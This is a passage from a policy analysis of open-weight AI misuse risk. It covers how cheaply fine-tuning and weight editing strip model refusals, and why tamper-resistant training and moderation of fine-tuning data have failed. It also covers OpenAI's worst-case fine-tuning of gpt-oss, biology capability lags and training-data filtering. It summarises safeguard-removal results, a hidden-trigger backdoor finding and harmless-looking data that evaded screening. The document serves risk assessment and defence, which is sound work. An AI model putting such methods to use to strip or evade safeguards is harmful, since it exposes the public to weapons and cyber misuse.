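The researchers' expertise is harder to discount. The model worked alone once it started, but people who knew what a realistic test required built the environment and chose the instructions. A beginner with $1,000 and a copy of GLM-5.3 would have neither. A skilled group could build its own version of this setup, and Epoch AI's spending suggests about $100,000 in computing would be enough.

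Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall. Mozilla says early access to closed models let it remove many deep flaws before attackers had comparable tools, and GLM-5.3 could not exploit flaws already fixed in the version it attacked.

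## Llama 2 and after: removing refusals by fine-tuning

GLM-5.3 never refused to attack Firefox, so Epoch AI had no refusals to remove. Other open-weight models do refuse some requests. GLM-5.2, for instance, refused most of CAISI's requests that stated a malicious purpose. Whether such refusals weaken attackers depends on how much it costs to remove them and how much ability the model loses. Since 2023, researchers have removed refusals for between a few cents and a few hundred dollars, usually with little loss of ability.

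### Why refusal training is shallow

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pre-training, when it learns to predict text from a very large collection that includes chemistry, biology and computer security. Refusal training comes afterwards and uses far fewer examples. It teaches the model to recognise and decline harmful requests, but leaves its knowledge in place.

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) describes a test in which the organisation Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models for help with terrorist activity and varied only the reason it gave. The models complied with 17% of requests when the stated reason was a wish to cause harm and 42% when it was research, although they had the same knowledge in both cases.

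Much of the effect of refusal training is also concentrated in the first few words of an answer, according to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). A model usually continues the way it begins, whether it opens with an apologetic refusal or starts to help, so a small change to how answers begin can undo a large amount of safety training.

Developers may be able to make safety training affect more of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that suppressed unsafe answers about three times as strongly as standard training, with an effect that lasted well past the opening words. The method improved resistance to jailbreaks that get past the start of an answer, but these are easier to resist than fine-tuning by someone who holds the weights.

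*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured the knowledge of Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters separately from their willingness to comply with dangerous requests. The knowledge test was a multiple-choice exam on subjects close to weapons work, with questions harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. On the biology part, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest, and removing refusals hardly changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the models with refusals removed complied with up to 95%.

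The researchers multiplied the two measures to estimate what a malicious user could get from a model:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

A model with 85% accuracy scores 0.04 if it complies with 5% of requests and 0.81 if it complies with 95%. This score, accuracy multiplied by compliance rate, is only a rough guide. Dombrowski and colleagues note that it is too high if models answer dangerous questions less accurately than exam questions.

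### Llama 2-Chat and GPT-3.5

Llama 2 70B was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it in July 2023, and Meta had put a lot of work into safety-training the chat version. A few months later, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reported that one GPU and less than $200 were enough to undo that training. The original chat model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the fine-tuned one refused five.

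The model lost no measurable general ability. Its score rose from 62% to 63% on MMLU and from 82% to 83% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Lermen and colleagues kept their training data and the altered model private to prevent misuse.

In the same month, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning could also remove refusals from a model whose weights were private. OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo by uploading examples, and ran the training itself. Ten harmful examples were enough to remove most of the model's refusals, at a cost of less than 20 cents.

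| | Llama 2-Chat 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Downloaded weights | OpenAI's fine-tuning service |
| Cost | Under $200 | Under $0.20 |
| Training examples | Not published | 10 |
| Measure | Harmful requests refused | Requests that got a maximally harmful answer |
| Before | 95% | 1.8% |
| After | 0.6% | 88.8% |

The measures differ, so the table doesn't show which model lost more of its protection. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5 for harm and counted only the fives. A model could stop refusing and still give an answer too vague to count.

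Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a popular set of harmless instructions, the share of maximally harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. A company that adapts a model for customer service could make it less safe without noticing.

The cost of removing refusals from open-weight models soon fell further. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing them from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and from the 8B version for less than 50 cents. The changes fit in a file of under 100 megabytes that other people could add to their own copies, so only one person needs the skill to make them. Models with their refusals removed now circulate on the same public sites as the originals, according to the Combating Terrorism Center.

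### What closed providers can do

A closed provider has several chances to stop harmful fine-tuning, because the customer's data and the finished model stay on its servers. It can screen the data, add safety examples to it, or test the model before the customer gets access. Qi and colleagues found weaknesses in all three defenses.

OpenAI was already screening training data in 2023, but its system flagged none of the researchers' harmful examples. A stricter check with GPT-4 flagged all 100 of them, but none of another ten examples that the researchers had written to look harmless. Training on those ten raised the share of maximally harmful answers from zero to 87.3%.

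After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, 91.8% of the model's answers were maximally harmful. Adding 100 safety examples to the training data reduced this to 23.0%, still far above the original model's 1.8%. Testing a fine-tuned model can miss hidden behaviour. One such model gave maximally harmful answers to 4.2% of ordinary test requests, but to 63.3% of those containing a secret trigger.

The researchers told OpenAI about their results before publishing them and thought it might add protections. Sixteen months later, *Illusory Safety* (2025), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, reported that fine-tuning could still remove the guardrails of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku despite the companies' moderation systems. That test is almost two years old, so it is weak evidence about providers' screening in late 2026.

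Providers can also limit the damage by choosing which models customers may fine-tune. Claude 3 Haiku was the strongest Anthropic model open to fine-tuning in that test, although Anthropic had released the much more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight months earlier. A weakness in a fine-tuning service therefore doesn't necessarily expose the provider's most capable closed models.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) concludes that when a model's weights are public, removing its refusals is far cheaper and can't be reversed. The 2023 prices don't support the claim about cost, since the attack through OpenAI's service cost about a thousandth of the budget for the attack on Llama 2. The claim about reversibility is stronger, because a provider that discovers a harmful fine-tuned model can delete it.

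### Training meant to resist tampering

If refusals are easy to remove because they are shallow, a developer could try to build a protection that survives fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a method called TAR. It first suppresses the model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. It then simulates many fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the parameters so that the attacks fail. In simplified form, the training minimises

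λ₁ × E[H(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × R(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and attack(θ) for the parameters after a simulated attack. H is low if the attacked model still does badly on dangerous material, and E averages H over different attacks. R is low if the model keeps its ordinary abilities. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims.

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and attacked the result in up to 26 ways. On the multiple-choice questions they used, guessing gives 25%:

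| Subject | Accuracy without TAR | With TAR, before attacks | With TAR, average after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

Accuracy had returned to more than 60% with every earlier method of suppressing biosecurity knowledge. TAR looked like a large improvement, though it lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points. It was much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks worked 63.9% of the time on a model whose refusals TAR had reinforced, compared with 72.5% on the ordinary model.

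Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), including several of the researchers behind the GPT-3.5 study, then tested the published TAR model in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They repeated three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random element in the training. In the best run of each attack, biosecurity accuracy rose above 60%, close to its level without TAR. The original results were within the range of the new ones, so nothing suggests they were wrong. But an average over many attacks understates the danger, because an attacker can try several times and keep the best result.

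The protected model had also lost more ability than was apparent from its general-knowledge score. Its accuracy fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on school mathematics problems and from 54.7% to 21.1% on a programming test. It often produced nonsense in reply to harmless biology questions such as "What is microbiology?" Few people would want to publish or use a model with those faults.

The method Qi and colleagues tested did not withstand a determined attacker, but they think a defence that makes tampering slower or more expensive can still be useful if its developers say clearly what it withstands. They compare this with the rating of household safes, some of which are certified to withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

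Newer defences have failed too, even against attacks that involve no fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, used well-known methods that the defences' developers had not systematically tested. Attack success rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the case. At the low end of that range, the protection held up fairly well, but an attacker can choose the method that works best.

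For an offensive baseline, the useful measure of a defence is how much it adds to an attacker's costs. The testing framework *TamperTest* moves towards this measure by tracking a model throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after. The attacker's cost is the number of training steps multiplied by the cost of each step. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a forum post, points out that nobody has rigorously studied how the number of steps changes with model size. A defence that adds $200 to the cost of misusing a small model may or may not add far more for a large one. Leaving dangerous material out of training altogether is a separate approach that has had better results so far.

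### Very large models

Llama 2-Chat had 70 billion parameters, while the leading open-weight models of 2026 have a trillion or more. Larger models need more hardware to fine-tune, so size could in principle have made removing refusals expensive.

According to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, an expert evaluating Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in April 2026 needed less than $500 of computing and about ten hours to reduce the model's refusals on standard tests from 100% to 5%. Kimi K2.5 has about 14 times as many parameters as Llama 2-Chat, but the budget was only two and a half times as large. One likely reason is that Kimi K2.5 needs relatively little computing per step, since it uses just 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, according to its model card, *Kimi K2.5*.

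In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) cut the refusals of GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller, 320-billion-parameter version of GLM-5.3, by 41 to 89 percentage points on seven tests and detected no change in its capability. The remaining refusals were mostly about violence, sexual content and hate, so they would hardly hinder someone building an exploit.

"Abliteration" is a common name for removing refusals by editing a model's weights directly. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) found that it was not uniformly harder on recent models in the Qwen, Gemma, Olmo and Mistral Small families than on their predecessors.

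The Combating Terrorism Center is more cautious about the largest models. It accepts that someone has removed refusals from a trillion-parameter model, but says the outcome at this scale is uncertain and the model's performance can suffer. It also noted that nobody outside Moonshot knew how Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would respond to having its refusals removed. A group with enough servers could remove them once and sell access to people who cannot run such a large model themselves.

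### Whether removal lowers capability

The studies of Llama 2-Chat and GLM-5.3-Flash found no loss of ability, and *Illusory Safety* reports that DeepSeek-R1 kept the quality of its answers. But Dombrowski and colleagues found that their fine-tuned Llama models did worse on harmless trivia questions, where a judging model rated their answers 10 to 30 percentage points below those of the original models. The loss was smaller in larger models, and editing the weights directly caused almost none. This suggests that removing refusals carelessly can damage a model, but that doing it carefully usually avoids the damage.

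Most of these tests use short questions, which could miss a one-point drop in per-step reliability that would matter in a long attack. By the same simple calculation as for The Last Ones, a drop from 98% to 97% per step would cut the chance of completing 32 steps from 52% to 38%.

*Cleave* (2026) tested models stripped of their refusals on offensive tasks, including attacks on live vulnerable systems. The more capable the original model was, the better its stripped version was at exploiting flaws. General progress in open-weight models therefore carries over to the stripped versions.

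### The score that attackers can use

An analyst estimating what attackers can do with an open-weight model should not lower its capability score for refusals. The $500 needed to remove them is a minor expense for a group that can already run the model. It is half of what Epoch AI spent on computing for each successful Firefox attack, and the group pays it only once.

Tests that leave refusals in place can badly understate how dangerous a model is. When Dombrowski and colleagues measured the unmodified Llama models, effective dangerous capability stayed roughly constant as the models grew, because the larger ones knew more but also refused more. On those results alone, the 405-billion-parameter model appeared no more dangerous than the smallest one.

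If a model refuses part of a capability test, the tester should therefore repeat the test on a version with refusals removed and use the better of the two scores. An attacker can keep both versions, so any capability lost by removing refusals matters only for tasks that the original refuses. Retesting will often raise cyber scores only slightly, because recent open-weight models seldom refuse cyber tasks, but it could raise biology scores much more. Even the better score may be too low if an attacker also fine-tunes the model to add dangerous skills. OpenAI tested this possibility with its open-weight model gpt-oss.

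Attackers can use a fine-tuning service to get close to the score a closed model gets with its safeguards off, but only if the provider offers that model for fine-tuning, fails to catch the harmful data and doesn't notice what the customer does afterwards. An analyst should check which closed models customers can fine-tune before assuming that private weights keep a model's full capability out of attackers' reach.

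## gpt-oss: OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning, and biology tests since

Fine-tuning can also teach a model skills it lacked. OpenAI published the weights of its 117-billion-parameter model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned copies to be as dangerous as they could make them in biology and cyber security. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that even these copies were slightly weaker overall than o3, a closed model OpenAI had released less than four months before gpt-oss-120b.

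The study helped OpenAI decide to release the model. It also shows what happens when a developer uses the best existing open-weight model as its reference point.

### Removing refusals and adding skill

Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss in two ways. Anti-refusal training rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them, and its scores on general benchmarks held up. Capability training then gave it practice in biology or hacking to improve its answers.

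One biology test consists of long questions about creating a biological threat, on which experts score about 20%. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, while the maliciously fine-tuned version scored above the experts. The zero reflects refusals rather than what the model knew, so the gap between the two scores doesn't show how much skill the fine-tuning added.

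The two kinds of training also suit different attackers. For capability training, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the ability to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Removing most of Kimi K2.5's refusals cost $500. A government could easily afford capability training, but most criminal groups would probably find a cheaper way to make money.

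### The biology results

For biology, the researchers trained the model on specialist questions and taught it to search the web while it worked. They then compared it with o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They used a version of o3 without refusals to represent the most an attacker could get from a closed model by evading its safeguards.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and human experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and open-weight models |
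|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | Above experts | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| Little-known practical knowledge | Below the experts' consensus answers | One point higher | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | Below experts | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | Below the 80th-percentile expert | Lower | Significantly above all three |

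The one-point lead over o3 is too small to matter, and it came from a near-final version of gpt-oss. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers the release version, o3 scored highest on that test too.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on the risks of biotechnology, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. o3 had been public for 111 days when gpt-oss came out, so by these tests the biology lag was just under four months. An ordinary user of gpt-oss would have been further behind, because OpenAI used its own training methods on the fine-tuned copies.

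Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open-weight models, and they acknowledge that this understates what an attacker could do with them. The comparison therefore overstates how much gpt-oss added, which makes it a cautious basis for deciding whether to release it. It is less suitable as an offensive baseline, because the strongest open-weight model of the time might have scored higher after the same fine-tuning.

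OpenAI had also filtered some hazardous biology text out of the model's original training data. An attacker might gain something by training the model on that text, but the researchers did not try this. They doubt the gain would come easily, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had seen more biology text.

### The cyber results

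Fine-tuning achieved much less in cybersecurity. The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and tested it on a separate set for professionals. Its score rose by less than the margin of error and ended 3 percentage points below o3's. On five simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints.

Most of the improvement in biology had come from removing refusals and from web access, and neither helped much with the cyber tasks. The original gpt-oss never refused them. The fine-tuned version didn't try to search the web in 74% of its attempts, and searching helped it make progress in only 4%. It mostly failed for reasons unrelated to hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early.

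The researchers tried other ways to raise the score, including training on a stronger model's successful solutions, but none added more than four points. Repetition was more promising, and they estimated that running the model 367 times on each professional challenge would solve 75% of them. An attacker looking for flaws in a copy of a program can tolerate that many failures, but on a live network the failures would probably alert the defenders.

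The gpt-oss result shows only what one team achieved with one training set, on a model that was still poor at long tasks, so it doesn't establish that fine-tuning adds little offensive skill in general. Z.ai turned GLM-5.2 into the much stronger GLM-5.3 by training it on long simulated tasks, whereas OpenAI's researchers used a few hundred puzzles and no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Z.ai may also have spent far more.

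### OpenAI's conditions for release

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune it to reach the company's "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry or in cyber security. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models.

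OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also found that, on most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. It treats such results as part of a broader judgement, but together the two questions amount to a rule:

S < H and S − B ≤ ε

S is the new model's capability after the most harmful fine-tuning its developer can devise, and H is the High threshold. B is the capability of the best open-weight model already available, and ε is the largest increase that still counts as small.

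Outsiders can't check OpenAI's thresholds for High capability. METR (2025) reviewed the fine-tuning methods before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. One of the six most urgent recommendations was to set out clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them.

This matters because o3 was already close to High in biology. According to METR, it beat the expert reference score on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and fell short only on finding errors in published protocols. The judgement that gpt-oss was below High therefore depended heavily on that kind of test. OpenAI partly addressed this concern by adding the test with unpublished protocols, on which o3 and gpt-oss also scored below the expert reference.

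METR's review also had limits. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post for approval. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to how an earlier draft differed from the published paper, though it says its conclusions did not change.

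### How small steps can add up

The second half of OpenAI's rule measures marginal risk, the extra danger a release adds to what already exists. Its weakness is that B can rise with every release. Suppose High is 100 points on some scale, the best open-weight model has 70, and a five-point increase counts as small. Five releases in a row could each pass and together bring open-weight models to 95 points. The same rule would have blocked a single 25-point jump, even though attackers would end up with an equally capable model either way.

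A sixth step would reach 100 and fail OpenAI's rule, because S would no longer be below H. A developer that tests only marginal risk would approve that step and every later one.

The reference point changed during OpenAI's own tests. At first, OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Before gpt-oss came out, Moonshot and Alibaba released Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. Adding these models to the comparison lowered OpenAI's estimate of the added risk, and it concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance open-weight models.

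OpenAI can reasonably argue that if an attacker can already download an equally capable model, keeping gpt-oss private protects nobody and denies it to legitimate users. The argument is weaker when a release adds a little to what attackers can already do, since every developer in a long series can justify its own small increase the same way.

Wallace and colleagues write that developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could otherwise push open-weight models to high or critical levels without any clear jump. The threshold H guards against this, but only if other developers have a similar one. Once another developer crosses H, OpenAI's rule would forbid even releases that make attackers no stronger.

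Another possible remedy is a different reference point. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) defines marginal risk as the increase in misuse beyond what closed models or existing technologies such as web search allow. Web search changes slowly, so comparing each model with it would show a large total increase in risk even if each release added only a little. Closed models keep improving, so a comparison with them has the same weakness as OpenAI's rule. A developer could also set the reference by date, for example by comparing each new model with the best open-weight model of two years earlier.

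Kapoor and colleagues also want more than a comparison of scores. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their framework: specify the threat, examine the existing risk, examine the existing defences, present evidence of the added risk, assess how hard that risk would be to defend against, and state the remaining uncertainties. A steady rise in capability may be tolerable if defences improve at the same pace. The gpt-oss study covers the threat and the added capability in detail but hardly touches on defences.

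In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found the evidence of marginal risk weak for several kinds of misuse and called for more research. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, also assessed marginal risk that year, and its report recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for now.

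By November 2026, the AI company Reflection had based its release decision on a comparison with other open-weight models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates Beam, Reflection's first open-weight model, as "Limited" for biological, chemical and cyber risks and for loss of control. That rating means Beam does not materially shift the balance between offence and defence or add to the threats from comparable open-weight models.

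Beam scored 61.0% on a test about human pathogens, the highest of 13 open-weight models, but GLM-5.2 scored 60.7%, so by this comparison Beam added almost nothing. The 13 models also included gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025. The lowest score was 48.3%, so Beam led gpt-oss-120b by at most 13 points. That may be a modest rise for 15 months, but it could be far more than Beam's 0.3-point lead over GLM-5.2.

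### How far behind open-weight models are in biology

There is much less evidence on biology than on cyber security. AISI and CAISI both measured how far GLM-5.2 trailed closed models in cyber security, but in biology CAISI tested only the safeguards.

Developers' own tests also vary widely. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory could not rule out that most of the models it tested for biological and chemical risks were in its "yellow zone", the middle of three risk levels. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of medium-sized open-weight models, leaves biological weapons out of its tests because making them takes specialised equipment.

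SaferAI found the open-weight model GLM-5.2 a few months behind the closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web, which cites TechCrunch. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the cyber test on it. The Next Web's article gives no biology scores and does not explain how SaferAI arrived at "a few months", so the result suggests a short lag but does not support a precise figure.

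A rough estimate is possible from SecureBio's knowledge tests. SecureBio ran them on GPT-5.5 in April 2026, shortly before its release, and Reflection later ran versions of them on its 13 open-weight models:

| Test | Expert reference | GPT-5.5 | Best open-weight model in Reflection's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 56.2% | Kimi K3, 59.3% |
| Human pathogens | 31% | 64.7% | Beam, 61.0% |
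| Rare specialist knowledge | 14% | 53.2% | Kimi K3, 47.9% |
| Virology | 21% | 52.0%, with images | GLM-5.2, 56.4%, text only |

Kimi K3 passed GPT-5.5's score on molecular biology about three months after GPT-5.5's release. On human pathogens and rare specialist knowledge, no open-weight model in Reflection's tests had reached GPT-5.5's score by November, more than six months after GPT-5.5's release. The lag on specialist knowledge may be even longer, because the best open-weight model still scored below GPT-5.2 about 11 months after that model's December 2025 release. GPT-5.2 scored 56.2% on the questions it did not refuse.

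The virology scores can't be used to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. GPT-5.5 took the full test, including questions about images, while the open-weight models took 107 text-only questions from a newer version. GLM-5.2's apparent lead may come entirely from this difference.

The best closed models have also improved since April. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives Astra a score of about 61% on both versions of the virology test, not counting questions it refused, which is about five points above GLM-5.2. But GLM-5.2's score is based on only 107 questions, so its margin of error is about nine points either way, and Astra's published chart again covers the full test with images.

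Even the estimates from the other three tests rest on small differences. GPT-5.5's lead over Kimi K3 in specialist knowledge is about five questions out of 96. Reflection used three open-weight models to grade those answers, so a stricter or more lenient grader could change the lead. Reflection may also have made open-weight models look weaker than they are by leaving out Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out that month, and by leaving the models' refusals in place and giving no credit for refused questions.

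These results are consistent with a biology lag of three months to about a year. The upper end is more plausible for difficult research questions than for routine laboratory knowledge. A defender who needs a cautious figure should use three or four months, since underestimating an attacker could be especially harmful in biology.

Longer tasks may show a larger gap, as they do in cyber security. Kimi K3 had the best average, 46.2%, among the open-weight models Reflection tested on a computer-based task that measures whether a model can get past biosecurity screening. A copy of Astra without biological safeguards scored 69.8% on SecureBio's own test of an advanced version of the task. But the tests differ, and Reflection's had only ten cases.

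The public cannot use that copy of Astra. Every version with the public safeguards refused the screening task every time. An early version without the system-level classifiers refused only 2.1% of requests, so its trained refusals would have offered almost no protection on this task if someone had bypassed the classifiers. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, and an updated version refused every request even without the classifiers.

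### From test scores to real help

Every model in Reflection's tests beat the expert reference on human pathogens by at least 17 points. The remaining lag would hardly matter if attackers lacked only that knowledge, but laboratory work also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of how far such tests fall short of estimating the real danger.

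Reflection ran a trial in which 20 people without a scientific or technical education had five hours to write a plan for producing a dangerous virus. Ten could use only an early version of Beam, and the other ten could use only Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans, and nobody did any laboratory work.

Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero. Participants averaged 0.4 points with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices.

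The trial is too small to support that conclusion. One high score among ten people is compatible with a true rate anywhere from less than 1% to almost 45%. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much either model added to what people could have found by themselves. It does suggest that most novices would make no progress in five hours.

The trial also does not show that Beam would be the safer model in the hands of a skilled attacker. In a separate test, Beam refused 65% of high-risk biology requests. Of the other 12 models, only Muse Glimmer (77%) and gpt-oss (61%) refused more than 36%. Refusals may therefore explain part of Beam's lower score, and an attacker with the weights could remove them.

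## Deep Ignorance and Kimi K3.1 Pro: leaving dangerous material out of training

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, so a developer may prefer training-data filtering, which removes the dangerous material before training so that the model never learns it. For biological facts, filtering has resisted tampering better than protections added to a finished model, but it has been much less effective against hacking skill.

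### How filtering works

Language models learn from hundreds of millions of documents, too many to check by hand. The simplest filter searches each document for words on a list, which is fast but can't distinguish a paper on making a virus more dangerous from a news report about a flu vaccine. A classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples, sorts documents by meaning but needs more computing power. Developers can combine the two methods by running the classifier only on documents that contain listed words.

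Any filter misses some dangerous documents and removes some harmless ones. A stricter filter misses less but costs the model more useful knowledge.

A model can also learn from a few sentences in an otherwise harmless document. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from phrases quoted in English texts, as Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out. They therefore filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge as a harmless substitute and measured the effect as

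slowdown = C_filtered / C_unfiltered

C_filtered is the compute used to train the filtered model, and C_unfiltered is the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token filtering. That model scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

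The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging, but the leading open-weight models have more than a thousand times as many parameters as the largest model in this study.

### The Deep Ignorance study

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology that could be relevant to weapons out of training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, one on unfiltered data and the others on filtered versions.

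The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used a classifier in the final stage to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged, and it removed 5.0% there. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The researchers tested the models with a public multiple-choice exam on harmless facts close to weapons work. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a second format, in which the model never saw the choices side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no overall loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading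 comprehension.

Before any tampering, filtering was about as effective as circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of a dangerous subject. But the filtered models were much harder to undo with fine-tuning. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of sensitive biology text, more than ten times as much as protections added after training could withstand. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles defeated circuit breaking, but it didn't give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

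This is a large improvement over earlier defences, but 10,000 steps are cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50, and that an attacker with suitable data could reverse the protection for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues stopped at 10,000 steps, so a full recovery might cost more.

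If the cost of a fine-tuning step rises in proportion to the number of parameters, the same run on a model 100 times as large would cost about $5,000. It might also need more steps. But a group that can run such a model could probably afford several attempts.

An attacker may find it harder to get suitable training data than computing power. The sensitive biology texts in the study came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help to assemble good data. That would stop most individuals, but probably not a government with its own specialists.

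### When the prompt supplies the missing information

A filtered model can still use a fact it never learned if someone puts that fact in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements filtering. But no combination of the methods resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

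O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little in such cases, because a person who can find the text could read it themselves. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a long project in which a model searches many papers, combines them and explains them to someone who could not follow them alone. Web access was one of the main reasons OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss improved in biology. Testing a filtered model without a search tool could therefore make it look safer than it is.

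The researchers also tried training models on false information about biological threats. This did not clearly improve on filtering and often raised the models' test scores, possibly by teaching them the subject's vocabulary. *DETER* (2026) describes a tamper-resistance method that adds active suppression to filtering during pre-training. Its experiments used medical knowledge and models of up to about a billion parameters, so they don't show whether the method works on dangerous knowledge or larger models.

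Another approach is to confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training and delete that part before release. According to Maiwald and colleagues, this gives the developer one model with the knowledge, which it can reserve for trusted users, and one without it. The developer could then publish weights that were up to date in most subjects but far behind its closed model in the dangerous one.

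### Genome models that never saw certain viruses

Some biological models learn from genetic sequences or proteins instead of ordinary text. Their developers usually publish the weights, and filtering the training data is the main safeguard. The training data for Evo 2, an open genome model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants.

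Fine-tuning can undo at least part of this exclusion. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, recovered some of the missing knowledge in less than an hour on one GPU, although in other cases much longer training had little effect. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* describes a similar test, in which fine-tuning improved some of the abilities the exclusion was supposed to limit. The researchers had no unfiltered copy of Evo 2 for comparison, so they couldn't tell how much of the lost ability had returned.

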